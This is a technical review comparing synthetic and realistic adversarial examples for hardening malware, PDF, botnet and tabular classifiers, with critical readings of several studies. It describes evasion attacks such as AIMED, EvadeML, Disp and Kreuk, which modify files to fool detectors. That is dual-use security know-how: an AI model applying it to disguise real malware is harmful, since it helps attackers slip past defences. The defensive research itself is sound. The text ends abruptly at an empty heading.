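The malware dataset has 8,792 malicious files and 8,792 benign ones. Half of the benign files are packed, meaning their contents are compressed or encrypted until they run. Malware authors often pack their files, so a detector trained on too few packed benign files may misclassify benign files as malicious because they are packed. Each file has 24,222 features, including its headers, sections and imported functions. The detector is a random forest of 100 trees with an AUC of 0.91.

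AIMED edits the files themselves using a genetic algorithm, which produces variants of a file, keeps the most promising and varies them again. A sandbox (an isolated test machine) checks that each variant still works before the detector scores it. AIMED works without information about the detector's internals.

PGD needs a gradient, which a random forest doesn't have. The team therefore trained a neural network on the same data as a stand-in, or surrogate, and ran PGD against that. The surrogate had the same AUC as the forest, but the forest may correctly classify an example that the surrogate misclassifies, so some of PGD's examples may have contained no useful information about the forest's mistakes.

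MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm too, but it edits feature vectors. It looks for small changes that alter the model's answer without breaking a set of rules. Some rules come from Microsoft's description of the file format, and others from patterns in the original files and in AIMED's output. For example, the number of imported functions marked as present cannot exceed the file's total number of imports. All of MoEvA2's examples satisfied the rules, compared with 2% of those from U-MoEvA2 (a version without the rules) and none of PGD's.

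The team generated adversarial examples from the same 1,500 malicious files with each attack and retrained the forest on each set.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered files (%) | Robust accuracy against AIMED (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| With PGD | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| With MoEvA2 | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| With U-MoEvA2 | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| With AIMED | 91.20 | 95.24 |

The test of the ordinary model used 1,069 malicious files, so PGD's gain of 0.58 points amounts to about six files. The standard error of each robust accuracy is about 1.3 points, and none of the synthetic attacks had an effect distinguishable from chance. AIMED's gain of 18.99 points amounts to about 200 files. AIMED also improved accuracy on unaltered files, by 0.60 points according to the paper's table but 1.60 according to its text.

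MoEvA2's rules drew partly on AIMED's own output, and its examples satisfied every rule and took almost as long to make as AIMED's. They still gave no protection, so satisfying the written rules was not enough, at least for this detector.

The team then increased the number of synthetic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, each made from a different malicious file, and robust accuracy stayed flat. This used nearly all of the roughly 6,150 malicious files in the training set. But the two methods were still far from having equal time. In the time AIMED takes to make 1,500 examples, PGD could make about 34 million by perturbing each file in many different ways. The test doesn't rule out some benefit from much greater variety, although the flat trend gives little reason to expect one.

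The mean cosine similarity with AIMED was 0.39 for all three synthetic attacks, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the directions differ. However, two random perturbations of 24,222 features would typically have a cosine of only about 0.006. It is also strange that the mean and standard deviation (0.17) match to two decimal places across the three attacks, since PGD changed almost every feature, while MoEvA2 and U-MoEvA2 changed only those that describe byte frequencies. A few features with very large values might dominate all the comparisons, but the reported averages are not enough to confirm this.

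AIMED also changed byte frequencies, along with many features for imported functions. It changed 350 features in more than half of its examples and 266 of them in every example. It never changed the features for imported libraries, because none of its edits adds a library.

Those 266 features suggest another explanation for AIMED's success in hardening. If the tool leaves the same traces in every file, the retrained forest may have learned to recognise them. That would help against AIMED but might not help against an attacker who makes different edits. The text experiment included a check for this, a second realistic attack called PWWS, but the malware experiment did not.

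The attacks differ most in size. Mean aggressiveness was 0.02 for PGD and MoEvA2, 0.01 for U-MoEvA2 and 42.26 for AIMED. The conference paper lists the standard deviation of 629.34 in MoEvA2's row, but Dyrmishi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024), lists it in AIMED's.

A standard deviation that large could arise if about one file in 220 had an aggressiveness of 9,400 and the rest were close to zero, so AIMED's mean may be a poor guide to a typical file. The team does report that AIMED's largest perturbation was much longer than PGD's.

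### Whether resemblance explains the results

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that synthetic examples help only when they are close to realistic ones. In the final version of the study, this means that they change the same features, in a similar direction and by a similar amount. The study finds no general trade-off between realism and usefulness, since PGD's botnet examples broke the domain rules and still gave full protection. It also concludes that the characteristics of the examples matter more than their number.

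The earlier version gave a different explanation, that synthetic examples help only if they cover as much of the feature space as realistic ones. It relied mainly on t-SNE plots, in which PGD's malware examples appeared far from the original malware, but the later measurement of aggressiveness showed that they had barely moved. The final version also withdrew a claim that PGD's and FENCE's botnet examples lay close together, because their positions changed between runs. The results for malware and text stayed the same while the explanation changed, so the team partly fitted the explanation to results they already knew.

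The published averages are enough for a rough test of the final explanation. The distance formula, introduced in the discussion of why resemblance could help, combines direction and size into a single distance between the synthetic and the realistic example. The table below expresses this distance as a multiple of the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. The last column is the gain in robust accuracy from synthetic hardening divided by the gain from realistic hardening. These gains use TextFooler as the test attack for text and PGD as the synthetic attack for malware.

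| Dataset | Cosine | Aggressiveness, synthetic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Estimated gap | Share of realistic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 31% |
| Tweet Offensive | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 42 | 3% |

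Rotten Tomatoes and Neris have almost the same cosine and gap, but synthetic training gave 31% of the gain from realistic training on Rotten Tomatoes and all of it on Neris. Tweet Offensive has a smaller gap than Neris or Virut but much weaker protection. A similar size isn't necessary for protection, since the sizes differ fourfold on Neris. Malware is the only domain where resemblance is low and synthetic training also fails.

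The mismatch may arise partly because the text measurements come from the last hidden layer, where any two successful attacks on a two-class model share some of their direction. The inputs have much less in common. DistilBERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, so "pKorly" becomes a string of odd pieces, while "faintly" remains ordinary English. Training on the fragments may teach the model little about synonyms. A measurement closer to the input might have shown low resemblance, which would fit the weak protection. The text result is therefore stronger evidence against this measure than against the general idea that resemblance predicts protection.

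The perturbation limits could explain the botnet result even if individual examples don't resemble each other. During hardening, PGD could change any modifiable feature, up to a total length of 12. FENCE had the same limit but also had to obey the domain rules. If the final test kept that limit, every perturbation available to FENCE was also available to PGD. This is the easy case described by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, where the cosine does not matter. Because PGD only approximates the worst case, hardening would not guarantee a score of 100% even then, but a high score would be much less surprising.

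The containment explanation also fits the text and malware domains. DeepWordBug swaps characters, which almost never turns a word into its synonym, so its possible changes do not include TextFooler's synonym replacements. In the malware experiment, PGD's changes were limited to 0.1, and AIMED's largest changes were far larger than PGD's.

PGD's stopping rule may explain the difference in size on Neris and Virut. During training, PGD stopped as soon as it fooled the current model, so it had to make larger changes as the model became more robust. If the team measured aggressiveness against the ordinary model, as seems likely, the values of 0.12 and 0.13 understate the size of the examples used later in training.

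The team generated the malware forest's adversarial examples before retraining and did not attack the retrained forest to make new ones, so the forest could not learn from attacks on its updated version. Most of PGD's examples were nearly identical to malware already in the training set, and such small changes seldom push a feature across one of the forest's thresholds. Retraining on these near-copies with the same "malicious" label would therefore have little effect, whatever the direction of the changes.

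PGD's failure on malware could therefore have at least four causes: the direction of its changes, their size, the choice of features and the surrogate network. The surrogate cannot be the only cause, since MoEvA2 also failed without one, but MoEvA2's changes were also tiny and affected few features. The type of model and the method of hardening also differ between the three domains. With so many differences among only three domains, many explanations would fit the results.

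Separating the causes would require changing one at a time. For malware, a researcher could lengthen PGD's perturbations without changing their direction, limit PGD to the features that AIMED changed, or replace the forest with the neural network so that no surrogate is needed. For botnets, a researcher could train with PGD but keep it from using the port 443 feature. If FENCE then succeeded, that shared feature would probably explain the original protection. These experiments could use the study's existing data and attacks.

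### Later views and related work

In her thesis, Dyrmishi still considers direction and size likely factors but says that they "are not exhaustive explanations". She also reports that the team tried other methods, including detectors of distribution shift and plots of the loss landscape, which show how a model's error varies around a point. These gave no meaningful results, and the team left them out. The paper therefore includes only the measures that seemed to separate success from failure, which makes a coincidental fit more likely. Dyrmishi also lists the use of a single model in each domain as a limitation.

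The thesis claims that if synthetic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will, whatever the computing budget. A fourfold increase in the number of examples, in two domains, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The thesis's proposal for future work does not depend on it. A defender who has some realistic examples, perhaps from past attacks, could use them to steer an attack that needs little computation towards a similar direction and size, or could learn domain rules from them and build those into PGD.

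A blog post on the study, *From Testing to Defenses* (2025), says that synthetic attacks help only when they push the model in the same direction as real attacks and affect the same critical features. This explanation no longer includes size, which fits the Neris and Virut results better. The post recommends using small sets of realistic examples to guide attacks that need less computation. It also warns that the findings may not extend to other model architectures, hardening methods or feature sets, and points to later work by Bostani and colleagues that varies more of these choices.

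No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest evidence on Windows malware comes from *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), which studied a type of model used in a commercial antivirus product. Its detector uses reports of what a program does in a sandbox, whereas the random forest used features of the file that can be read without running it. The researchers trained the detector on adversarial examples from a reinforcement learning system that makes only changes an attacker could make without breaking the program. At first, nearly 100% of attacks succeeded, but after several rounds of attack and retraining, about 0% did.

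Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that gradient-based perturbations rarely correspond to working programs and are irrelevant to defence against real attackers. They add that hardening against one kind of change can reduce robustness to others, so a defender should train on the full range of feasible changes, and possibly only on those. Their result agrees with AIMED's success in hardening the random forest. It also has the same limitation, because the attacks' near-zero success rate applies to the kinds of changes the model trained on. An attacker who finds a function-preserving change outside that set could still evade detection. The botnet result is a counterexample to the broader claim that infeasible perturbations are irrelevant, provided that FENCE's examples correspond to traffic a botnet could send.

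## Adding domain rules to synthetic examples: PDF malware and tabular data

A defender can also run the attack in feature space, where it needs little computation, and forbid changes that no attacker could make. Such rules brought no protection in the Windows malware experiment, but that was a poor test because MoEvA2's changes were so small. PDF malware provides a better test because researchers retrained the same detectors with and without a rule.

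### Four PDF detectors and a realistic test

Tong, Li and colleagues compared synthetic and realistic training on four detectors in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019.

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use this structure. Each of their features is one if the file contains a certain path through its objects and zero if it doesn't. The path /OpenAction/JS, for instance, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. SL2013 has 6,087 such features. Hidost, its successor, merges paths with similar meanings and has 961.

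The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the standardised values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

The realistic attack was EvadeML, a genetic algorithm that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in an actual PDF for up to 20 generations. Like AIMED, it tests variants in a sandbox and needs no knowledge of the detector's internals. Tong and colleagues ran it on 100 malicious files kept out of training and counted how often it failed.

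Their synthetic attack works on the feature vector alone. Its objective is

minimise f(x) + λ × c(x_M, x),

where x_M is the original malicious vector, f(x) is the detector's score (higher means more malicious) and c is the squared Euclidean distance. When the features are ones and zeros, c is simply the number of features flipped. With λ = 0.005, a flip is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The search changes one feature at a time until no single change helps, then starts again from other random points. It has no other limits, so it can delete the script from the vector of a file whose only harmful part is that script.

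Tong and colleagues adversarially retrained the detector in repeated rounds, attacking its current version each time. For comparison, they did the same with EvadeML, using 40 malicious files. The table gives the percentage of the 100 test files on which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Ordinary | Retrained on synthetic examples | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
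| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | not needed |

On the two structural detectors, synthetic retraining stopped more than half of the previously successful attacks, but far more attacks still succeeded than after retraining with EvadeML. On PDFRate-R, synthetic retraining did at least as well as EvadeML. PDFRate-B resisted every attack without hardening, although it differs from PDFRate-R only in recording whether each value is zero rather than the value itself. The choice of features therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of training examples.

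Earlier work had reported SL2013's robustness as 0% rather than 16%. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in EvadeML that made it evaluate the wrong feature vectors. They also found that the number of retraining rounds matters, since SL2013 needed ten rounds on EvadeML and the attack began to fail substantially only after the sixth. The random forest in the hardening study had only one round.

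Synthetic retraining also weakened detection at very low false-positive rates, where a malware filter has to work because almost everything it scans is harmless. When at most 1% of harmless files could trigger an alarm, the retrained Hidost caught noticeably fewer malicious files than before. PDFRate-R had a similar loss below about 1.5%. The usual summary measure, ROC AUC, didn't reveal these losses, since it was still about 99% or more for the retrained detectors on unaltered files. Retraining on EvadeML did no comparable damage to either Hidost or PDFRate-R.

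### Features an attacker cannot change

Tong and colleagues then added a single rule to the synthetic attack. They define conserved features as those that an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malicious function. The objective stays the same, but the search may no longer touch these features:

minimise f(x) + λ × c(x_M, x) such that x_i = x_M,i for every i in S,

where S is the set of conserved features.

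To find them, the researchers deleted the objects of a malicious file one at a time and ran each result in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, the object's path became a candidate. They then swapped the object for one from a benign file, and kept the path only if this also stopped the behaviour. Since malicious files differ, they finally merged the lists from many files, dropping a path if at least three times as many files could do without it as needed it.

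This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Half of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript. Others, such as /Pages, are as common in ordinary documents as in malicious ones. Tong and colleagues had no set of conserved features for PDFRate-R, because "conserved" is hard to define for features that can take any value.

Ordinary statistical methods would have missed most of these features. Selecting only eight of SL2013's features with a linear model yielded three of the conserved ones, and including them all took 510 features. The features that best separate malicious files from benign ones often reflect attackers' laziness. For example, many malicious PDFs name no author, which an attacker can easily fix.

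With the conserved features fixed, synthetic retraining raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%, while PDFRate-B stayed at 100%. The loss at low false-positive rates also shrank, but some remained. AUC was above 99.9% for SL2013 and PDFRate-B and about 99.8% for Hidost.

A likely reason is that the unrestricted search removes the evidence the detector uses. Suppose a malicious file differs from an ordinary document mainly in the path to its script. The search removes that path, and the new vector is almost identical to that of a harmless document. The defender still labels it malicious. Training on this example will either make the detector raise alarms on harmless documents or fail to improve it. Preserving the script path keeps the training example distinguishable from harmless files. This would explain both the higher robustness and the smaller loss at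 low false-positive rates, although the experiments did not isolate the mechanism.

The rule would barely change the measures of resemblance. Tong and colleagues did not report cosines, but a hypothetical case shows how small the effect could be. Suppose the unrestricted search flips 100 features, three of them conserved, and EvadeML flips 50 of the other 97. Both start from the same file, so they flip any shared feature in the same direction, and the cosine is 50/√(100 × 50) = 0.71. Leaving the three conserved features unflipped raises it only to 50/√(97 × 50) = 0.72. Three features out of 100 barely affect the average direction, but whether a working file with that vector exists can depend on them.

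The result also fits poorly with the containment argument, which helped to explain the botnet experiment. The unrestricted search permits every change that the restricted search does, and more, so with perfect training its examples should have protected the detectors at least as well. Instead, they gave both structural detectors less protection. Covering a wide range of changes seems to help only when the model can learn the examples without misclassifying harmless files.

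The method's sensitivity to the exact list remains unclear. Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, which an expert might have listed by hand. SL2013 reached 100% robustness with this shorter list, compared with 87% with the full one. Hidost reached 53%, which is worse than fixing no features. The short list contains the same four paths for both detectors, so a rule that works for one detector may fail on a similar one.

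### Attacks that the detectors had not met

When Tong and colleagues tested other attacks, retraining on EvadeML was the less safe choice for a structural detector, although it had looked safer in the earlier results.

MalGAN uses a neural network to add features to a malicious file's feature vector until the detector classifies it as benign. Detectors retrained on EvadeML had 0% robustness against MalGAN in most cases, while all three detectors retrained with conserved features had 100%. The researchers treat MalGAN as realistic because someone could add the matching objects to a PDF, but they did not build the files. MalGAN is therefore a constrained feature-space attack, and the 0% result is weaker evidence than a result from tested files like EvadeML's would be.

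But attacks on actual files gave a similar result. Mimicry+ edits a malicious PDF to resemble the files that the detector scores as most benign. It largely defeated the version of PDFRate-R retrained on EvadeML, but the versions retrained in feature space resisted it. The researchers also wrote an attack that exploits a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction to hide the conserved features. A detector that used only those features fell to 0%, and PDFRate-R retrained on EvadeML fell to 30%. PDFRate-B retrained with conserved features still scored 98%. Those features had constrained its training examples, and the detector could still rely on others.

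Reverse Mimicry, which inserts a malicious script into a benign file, was the exception. It evaded most detectors retrained on EvadeML and some of those retrained with conserved features. The script can sit on a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, and retraining can't separate two files that have the same feature vector.

These results are evidence against making training data resemble one known attack as closely as possible. Training on EvadeML's own output, the closest possible match, gave detectors 96% to 98% robustness against EvadeML but left them vulnerable to other tools. A defender who chose synthetic examples by their cosine similarity to a single attack could end up with the same narrow protection. The synthetic search resembled EvadeML less but could make a wider range of changes, adding almost any path, as MalGAN does, and removing most of them.

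But the comparison doesn't show that realistic examples are worse in general. EvadeML retraining began from 40 files, so ten rounds could add at most 400 examples, while the synthetic procedure attacked all 5,586 malicious files in the training set. EvadeML also took the material it inserted from a fixed stock of benign PDFs. The comparisons also label PDFRate-B as "retrained on EvadeML", although it needed no retraining and was the ordinary model. The narrow protection may reflect too few files and too little variety rather than any drawback of working malware. Running EvadeML on the whole training set, or mixing several realistic attacks, would help settle this. Mixing attacks is close to what Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend, which is training on the full range of feasible changes.

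### Newer PDF detectors

More recent work focuses on better features rather than retraining. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, argue that adversarial training cannot make up for features that an attacker can easily manipulate. Their system rewrites each PDF object in a form like assembly language, and a language model turns the result into a vector. A graph neural network then classifies the whole file using these vectors and the links between objects.

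The most robust version was 100% robust against realistic attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.07% on the baseline dataset. Its accuracy was 99.93% on that dataset and 96.62% on a larger, more varied one. Liu and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 4.96% for the method based on conserved features. A mail filter scanning a million harmless PDFs would raise 700 false alarms at the lower rate and 49,600 at the higher one. Liu and colleagues also cite a case in which retraining a PDF detector on adversarial examples pushed the false-positive rate to 85%.

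The 4.96% is consistent with the AUC of over 99% in the earlier experiments, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. But it means the robustness figures from those experiments are little help in judging whether anyone could deploy the detectors.

Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the new features rather than to adversarial examples. If they are right, the detector is protected by the second route described earlier, in which an attack changes the model's scores only slightly. It would then matter much less whether the training examples resemble attacks. The system is also harder to test, since an attacker who knows how it works might look for edits that earlier tools never tried.

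### How rules between columns are written and enforced

For a table of loans or network connections, the impossible changes mostly involve relationships between columns. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, studied four datasets with such rules:

- **Phishing addresses** (63 features, 14 relations between features). A hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it.
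- **Credit** (28 features before encoding, about 10 relations). The task is to predict whether a borrower will repay, and the attacker cannot alter the 19 features that the lender controls.
- **Botnet traffic** (756 features, 360 rules). A packet cannot exceed 1,500 bytes, and the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections.
- **Intensive care** (186 features, about 30 relations). The task is to predict whether a patient will survive.

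The attack enforces the rules in two ways. The first is a penalty. For each rule it computes how far the current vector is from obeying it, and subtracts the total from the loss that it tries to raise:

L = classification loss − Σ penalty(x, ω).

If a vector has a hostname of 30 characters in an address of 25, the rule that a hostname can't be longer than its address could add a penalty of 5. The gradient then points towards changes that both fool the model and reduce the violation. The attack also has a repair step. Where a rule fixes one feature exactly, such as a total, the attack recalculates that feature from the others after every move. Without this step, 30.4% of attacks on one credit model (TabNet) failed, compared with 6.3% with it. The step made no difference on phishing addresses, probably because most of the rules there are inequalities, which don't give an exact value to recalculate.

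The full attack runs this gradient method first. Where that method fails, it runs MoEvA2, the slower genetic search also used in the malware experiment.

An earlier gradient attack also obeyed the rules but was far too weak, succeeding on only 132 records across the four datasets and five types of neural network. The new gradient method succeeded on all of those and on 6,597 more. One credit model, RLN, classified 68.3% of the attacked class correctly. The old attack did not lower that figure, while the new one reduced it to 0.2%. Studies that found rules to be a natural defence may also have used weak attacks, which make any model look robust.

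Experts usually write domain rules by hand. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) instead extracted them from the data with a tool from database research. They judged each set of rules by its completeness, the share of genuine records that obey every rule, and its soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that the rules catch.

| Rules extracted from bank marketing data | Completeness (%) | Soundness (%) |
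|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1 | 7.1 |
| 5,000 | 88.3 | 75.1 |
| 3.5 million | 14.4 | 100.0 |

Even the best-balanced set, with 5,000 rules, rejected more than a tenth of genuine records and missed a quarter of the broken ones. Missing impossible records lets useless or confusing examples into the training set, while rejecting possible ones keeps out examples that an attacker could use.

A rule can hold throughout a dataset without constraining an attacker. One of the hand-written reference rules for the bank data is true by definition: a client who was not contacted in an earlier campaign has no recorded outcome from it. Another is that administrative staff have a secondary education. Every record in the sample satisfies this rule, but an administrative worker could have a degree.

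Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether the rules helped produce vectors that real web pages could match. They took 11 real phishing pages, computed altered vectors that would evade a detector, and tried to edit each page by hand to match. At best this worked for about 55% of the pages. Using the extracted rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven pages is a small sample, but the result suggests that a vector can satisfy thousands of rules and still have no matching page.

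### Robustness measured with and without the rules

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the attack in *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark of more than 200 models. They attacked only records of the critical class, such as phishing URLs or loans that would go unpaid, and limited the total change to each record to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. They tested each model against two versions of the attack, only one of which used the domain rules. The table shows the percentage of critical records that ordinary models classified correctly.

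| Data and model | No attack | Attack ignores the rules | Attack obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| Phishing addresses, RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 73.1 | 5.3 |

Testing with an attack that ignored the rules would have made all four models look robust. The benchmark counts an example that breaks a rule as a failed attack, on the assumption that a monitoring system would reject it. On the credit data, this attack produced almost no valid examples, so it did not change the score.

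The direction of this error depends on how the tester counts invalid examples. Many studies of synthetic examples count every misclassified vector as a successful attack, whether or not it could exist. Ignoring the rules would then make the same models look weaker than they are. A robustness figure for tabular data is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states how it treated invalid examples.

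The gap between a model's scores against the two kinds of attack often narrowed after adversarial training. With that training, the TabTransformer for the credit data scored 73.9% against the attack that ignored the domain rules and 70.3% against the one that obeyed them. On the intensive care data, the correlation between the two scores across models rose from 0.62 with ordinary training to 0.91 with adversarial training.

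### Whether training needs the rules

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues also trained their networks on ordinary PGD examples, which ignore the rules, and tested them against the attack that obeys them. This is close to the botnet experiment in the hardening study, but with more models and datasets. Each cell gives robust accuracy in percent before and after adversarial training.

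| Model | Phishing addresses | Credit | Botnet traffic | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

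Robustness rose in 15 of the 20 cases, sometimes by more than 60 points, so examples that break the rules can protect against attacks that obey them. But not every gain reflects real robustness. One TabNet model caught more disguised phishing addresses because it labelled far more addresses of all kinds as phishing. The accuracy, precision and recall in *Tabular Bench* imply that its false-positive rate on web addresses rose from about 5% to 59%. Two other TabNet models did the opposite and almost entirely stopped recognising the critical class.

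The RLN credit model is the best evidence that the protection can be real. Its robust accuracy rose from 0% to 63%, while the share of good loans it wrongly rejected rose only from about 37% to 39%.

Containment plausibly explains the successes, as it did the botnet result, if PGD's size limit in training was at least the 0.5 allowed to the attack. The failures show that containment alone is not enough. The accuracy of VIME's credit model under attack rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%, and its accuracy without an attack hardly changed, so the model had not collapsed. PGD may have missed the worst cases during training, or this type of network may have been unable to learn from them.

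Adding more varied data helped VIME more than adversarial training alone had. Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with Cutmix, which makes a new record from half the features of one record and half the features of another in the same class. VIME's robust accuracy on the credit data rose to 52.9%, and it wrongly rejected fewer good loans than before but missed more bad ones. Joining two records can break the rules between columns, so even here the benefit didn't depend on every training record being possible.

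A direct test would train otherwise identical networks with and without the rules, and neither paper did this. The PDF experiments come closest, and in them the rule helped both structural detectors. In the hardening study's botnet experiment, training reached 100% either way. Rules may help most when an unrestricted attack would erase whatever makes an example malicious. Deleting a script from a PDF's vector does that, but small changes to traffic counts may not.

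Computing time is one obstacle to a direct test. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a defence against their attack but did not try it. Their attack uses a logic solver to make each example obey the rules, and running it on every batch of training data could be too slow. The gradient part of the Constrained Adaptive Attack is a better candidate because it runs about 75 times as fast as the genetic search. A researcher could train the same network once with that method and once with PGD, using the same size limit, and compare robustness and false alarms.

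The limit on the size of changes may matter more than the domain rules. The TabNet model for phishing addresses had 91.8% robust accuracy when changes were limited to 0.5, but 0% when Simonetto and colleagues raised the limit to 5. *Tabular Bench* also includes the Windows malware data from the hardening study. Every ordinary network kept at least 93% robust accuracy on that data against the attack that obeyed the rules, and *Tabular Bench* treats the problem as solved. But it did not test the networks against modified programs such as AIMED's.

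## Training on broken program files shaped like real attacks

The PDF and tabular experiments don't settle whether a training example has to be possible. Detectors that read a program's raw bytes allow a more direct test. They have no feature extraction step, so almost any list of byte values can be saved as a file, though few such files would run. Two linked studies compared training on working attack files with training on broken ones.

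Both mainly used MalConv, a neural network that reads up to about two million bytes. Byte values are codes rather than quantities, so the network first replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, called its embedding. It then scans the file with a set of filters and keeps each filter's maximum response over the whole file (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026, *EXE-Bench*). A short stretch of bytes anywhere in the file can therefore strongly affect the output.

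### Training on working attacks

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) hardened MalConv against three realistic attacks. IPR (in-place replacement) swaps instructions for equivalent ones or changes their order. Disp (displacement) moves blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Kreuk, named after a researcher who introduced it, adds bytes, which never run, to the end of the file. Disp and Kreuk can increase the file size, within a set limit of 1%, 3% or 5%.

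The attacker knows the detector's parameters, and all three attacks use its gradients. IPR and Disp keep an edit only if the resulting change in the file's embedding has a positive cosine similarity with the loss gradient. PGD follows the same signal, which gives some reason to expect these realistic attacks to resemble synthetic examples, but neither study measured the resemblance.

The data consisted of 278,316 Windows files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines. A file counted as malicious if at least 40 engines flagged it and benign if none did. IPR and Disp need files that can be disassembled, and 126,009 files qualified, whereas earlier work had attacked only 200 files.

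Computing time was the main obstacle. At the earlier speed of 4,424 seconds per IPR attack, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues made the code faster, limited the training attacks to 1 to 10 rounds of edits, and divided the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers. One pass then took one to ten days.

Each attack had up to 200 rounds to disguise each of 100 malicious files. It succeeded on a file if the file's score fell below the threshold at which the detector flags 0.1% of benign files. Training on Disp reduced Disp's success rate from 90% to 5% in the best case. Training on IPR reduced IPR's from 26% to 6%, and training on Kreuk reduced Kreuk's from 84% to 30%. Each reduction comes from a different detector, tested against the attack it had trained on.

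The next table shows how protection carried over after one full pass. The middle columns give attack success rates as percentages, and the last gives the percentage of unaltered malware detected at the same threshold. The Disp and IPR rows average the results of several detectors trained with different numbers of rounds.

| Training | Disp attack | IPR attack | Kreuk attack | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
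| Ordinary | 90 | 26 | 84 | 96 |
| Random Disp edits | 78 | 28 | 80 | 95 |
| Disp | 14 | 15 | 65 | 95 |
| IPR | 81 | 10 | 83 | 95 |
| Kreuk (1% budget) | 66 | 16 | 30 | 90 |
| All three attacks | 14 | 13 | 21 | 91 |
| Greedy (broken files) | 67 | 22 | 54 | 86 |

Training on Disp or Kreuk examples gave some protection against the other attack, while training on IPR examples did little against either. Disp and Kreuk both insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, which probably explains why the protection carried over. One round of Disp edits per training file reduced Kreuk's success rate only from 84% to 79%, but ten rounds, which made the inserted bytes more misleading, reduced it to 55%.

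Training on randomly edited files helped much less, even though the files still worked. Training on Disp edits made without the gradient reduced Disp's success to 78%, compared with 13% for guided edits with the same limit of five rounds. Training on files with random bytes appended reduced Kreuk's success only to 79%. Training on random IPR edits had no effect, and those edits took almost four times as long to make as guided ones. Working files with the right kind of edit were not enough if the edits did not mislead the detector.

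Training on all three attacks together also helped against edits outside the training set, such as renaming or adding sections of a file. The hardened detector averaged 49% robust accuracy against these edits, compared with 23% for the ordinary one. Some of the edits occasionally broke the files, so not every test case was a realistic attack.

### Greedy training

The training files may not need to run if exposure to misleading bytes is what matters. Lucas and colleagues tested this with a method they call Greedy. It finds the bytes that most influence the detector's output using integrated gradients, which score each byte by adding up gradients along a path from an empty file to the real one. It then overwrites the top 1% of bytes with the values that mislead the detector most. The resulting file is almost never a working program.

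Training with Greedy lowered the success rates of all three attacks, though far less than training on each attack itself did. The paper's figures are relative reductions of 26% for Disp, 16% for IPR and 36% for Kreuk, which equal drops of about 23, 4 and 30 percentage points.

Training on Greedy's broken files protected better against all three attacks than training on working files with random Disp edits did, including against Disp itself, which succeeded 67% of the time compared with 78%. Greedy's files also protected against Disp about as well as Kreuk training did.

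But training with Greedy reduced detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 86%. Lucas and colleagues suspect this happened because broken files differ too much from ordinary ones. Raising Greedy's budget to 3% or 5% reduced detection further. Training on working files can also reduce detection. When Kreuk training included budgets up to 5%, detection fell to 17% and 94% of attacks succeeded. The detection threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1% had become so high that malware needed little disguise to score below it.

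### How GreedyBlock differs

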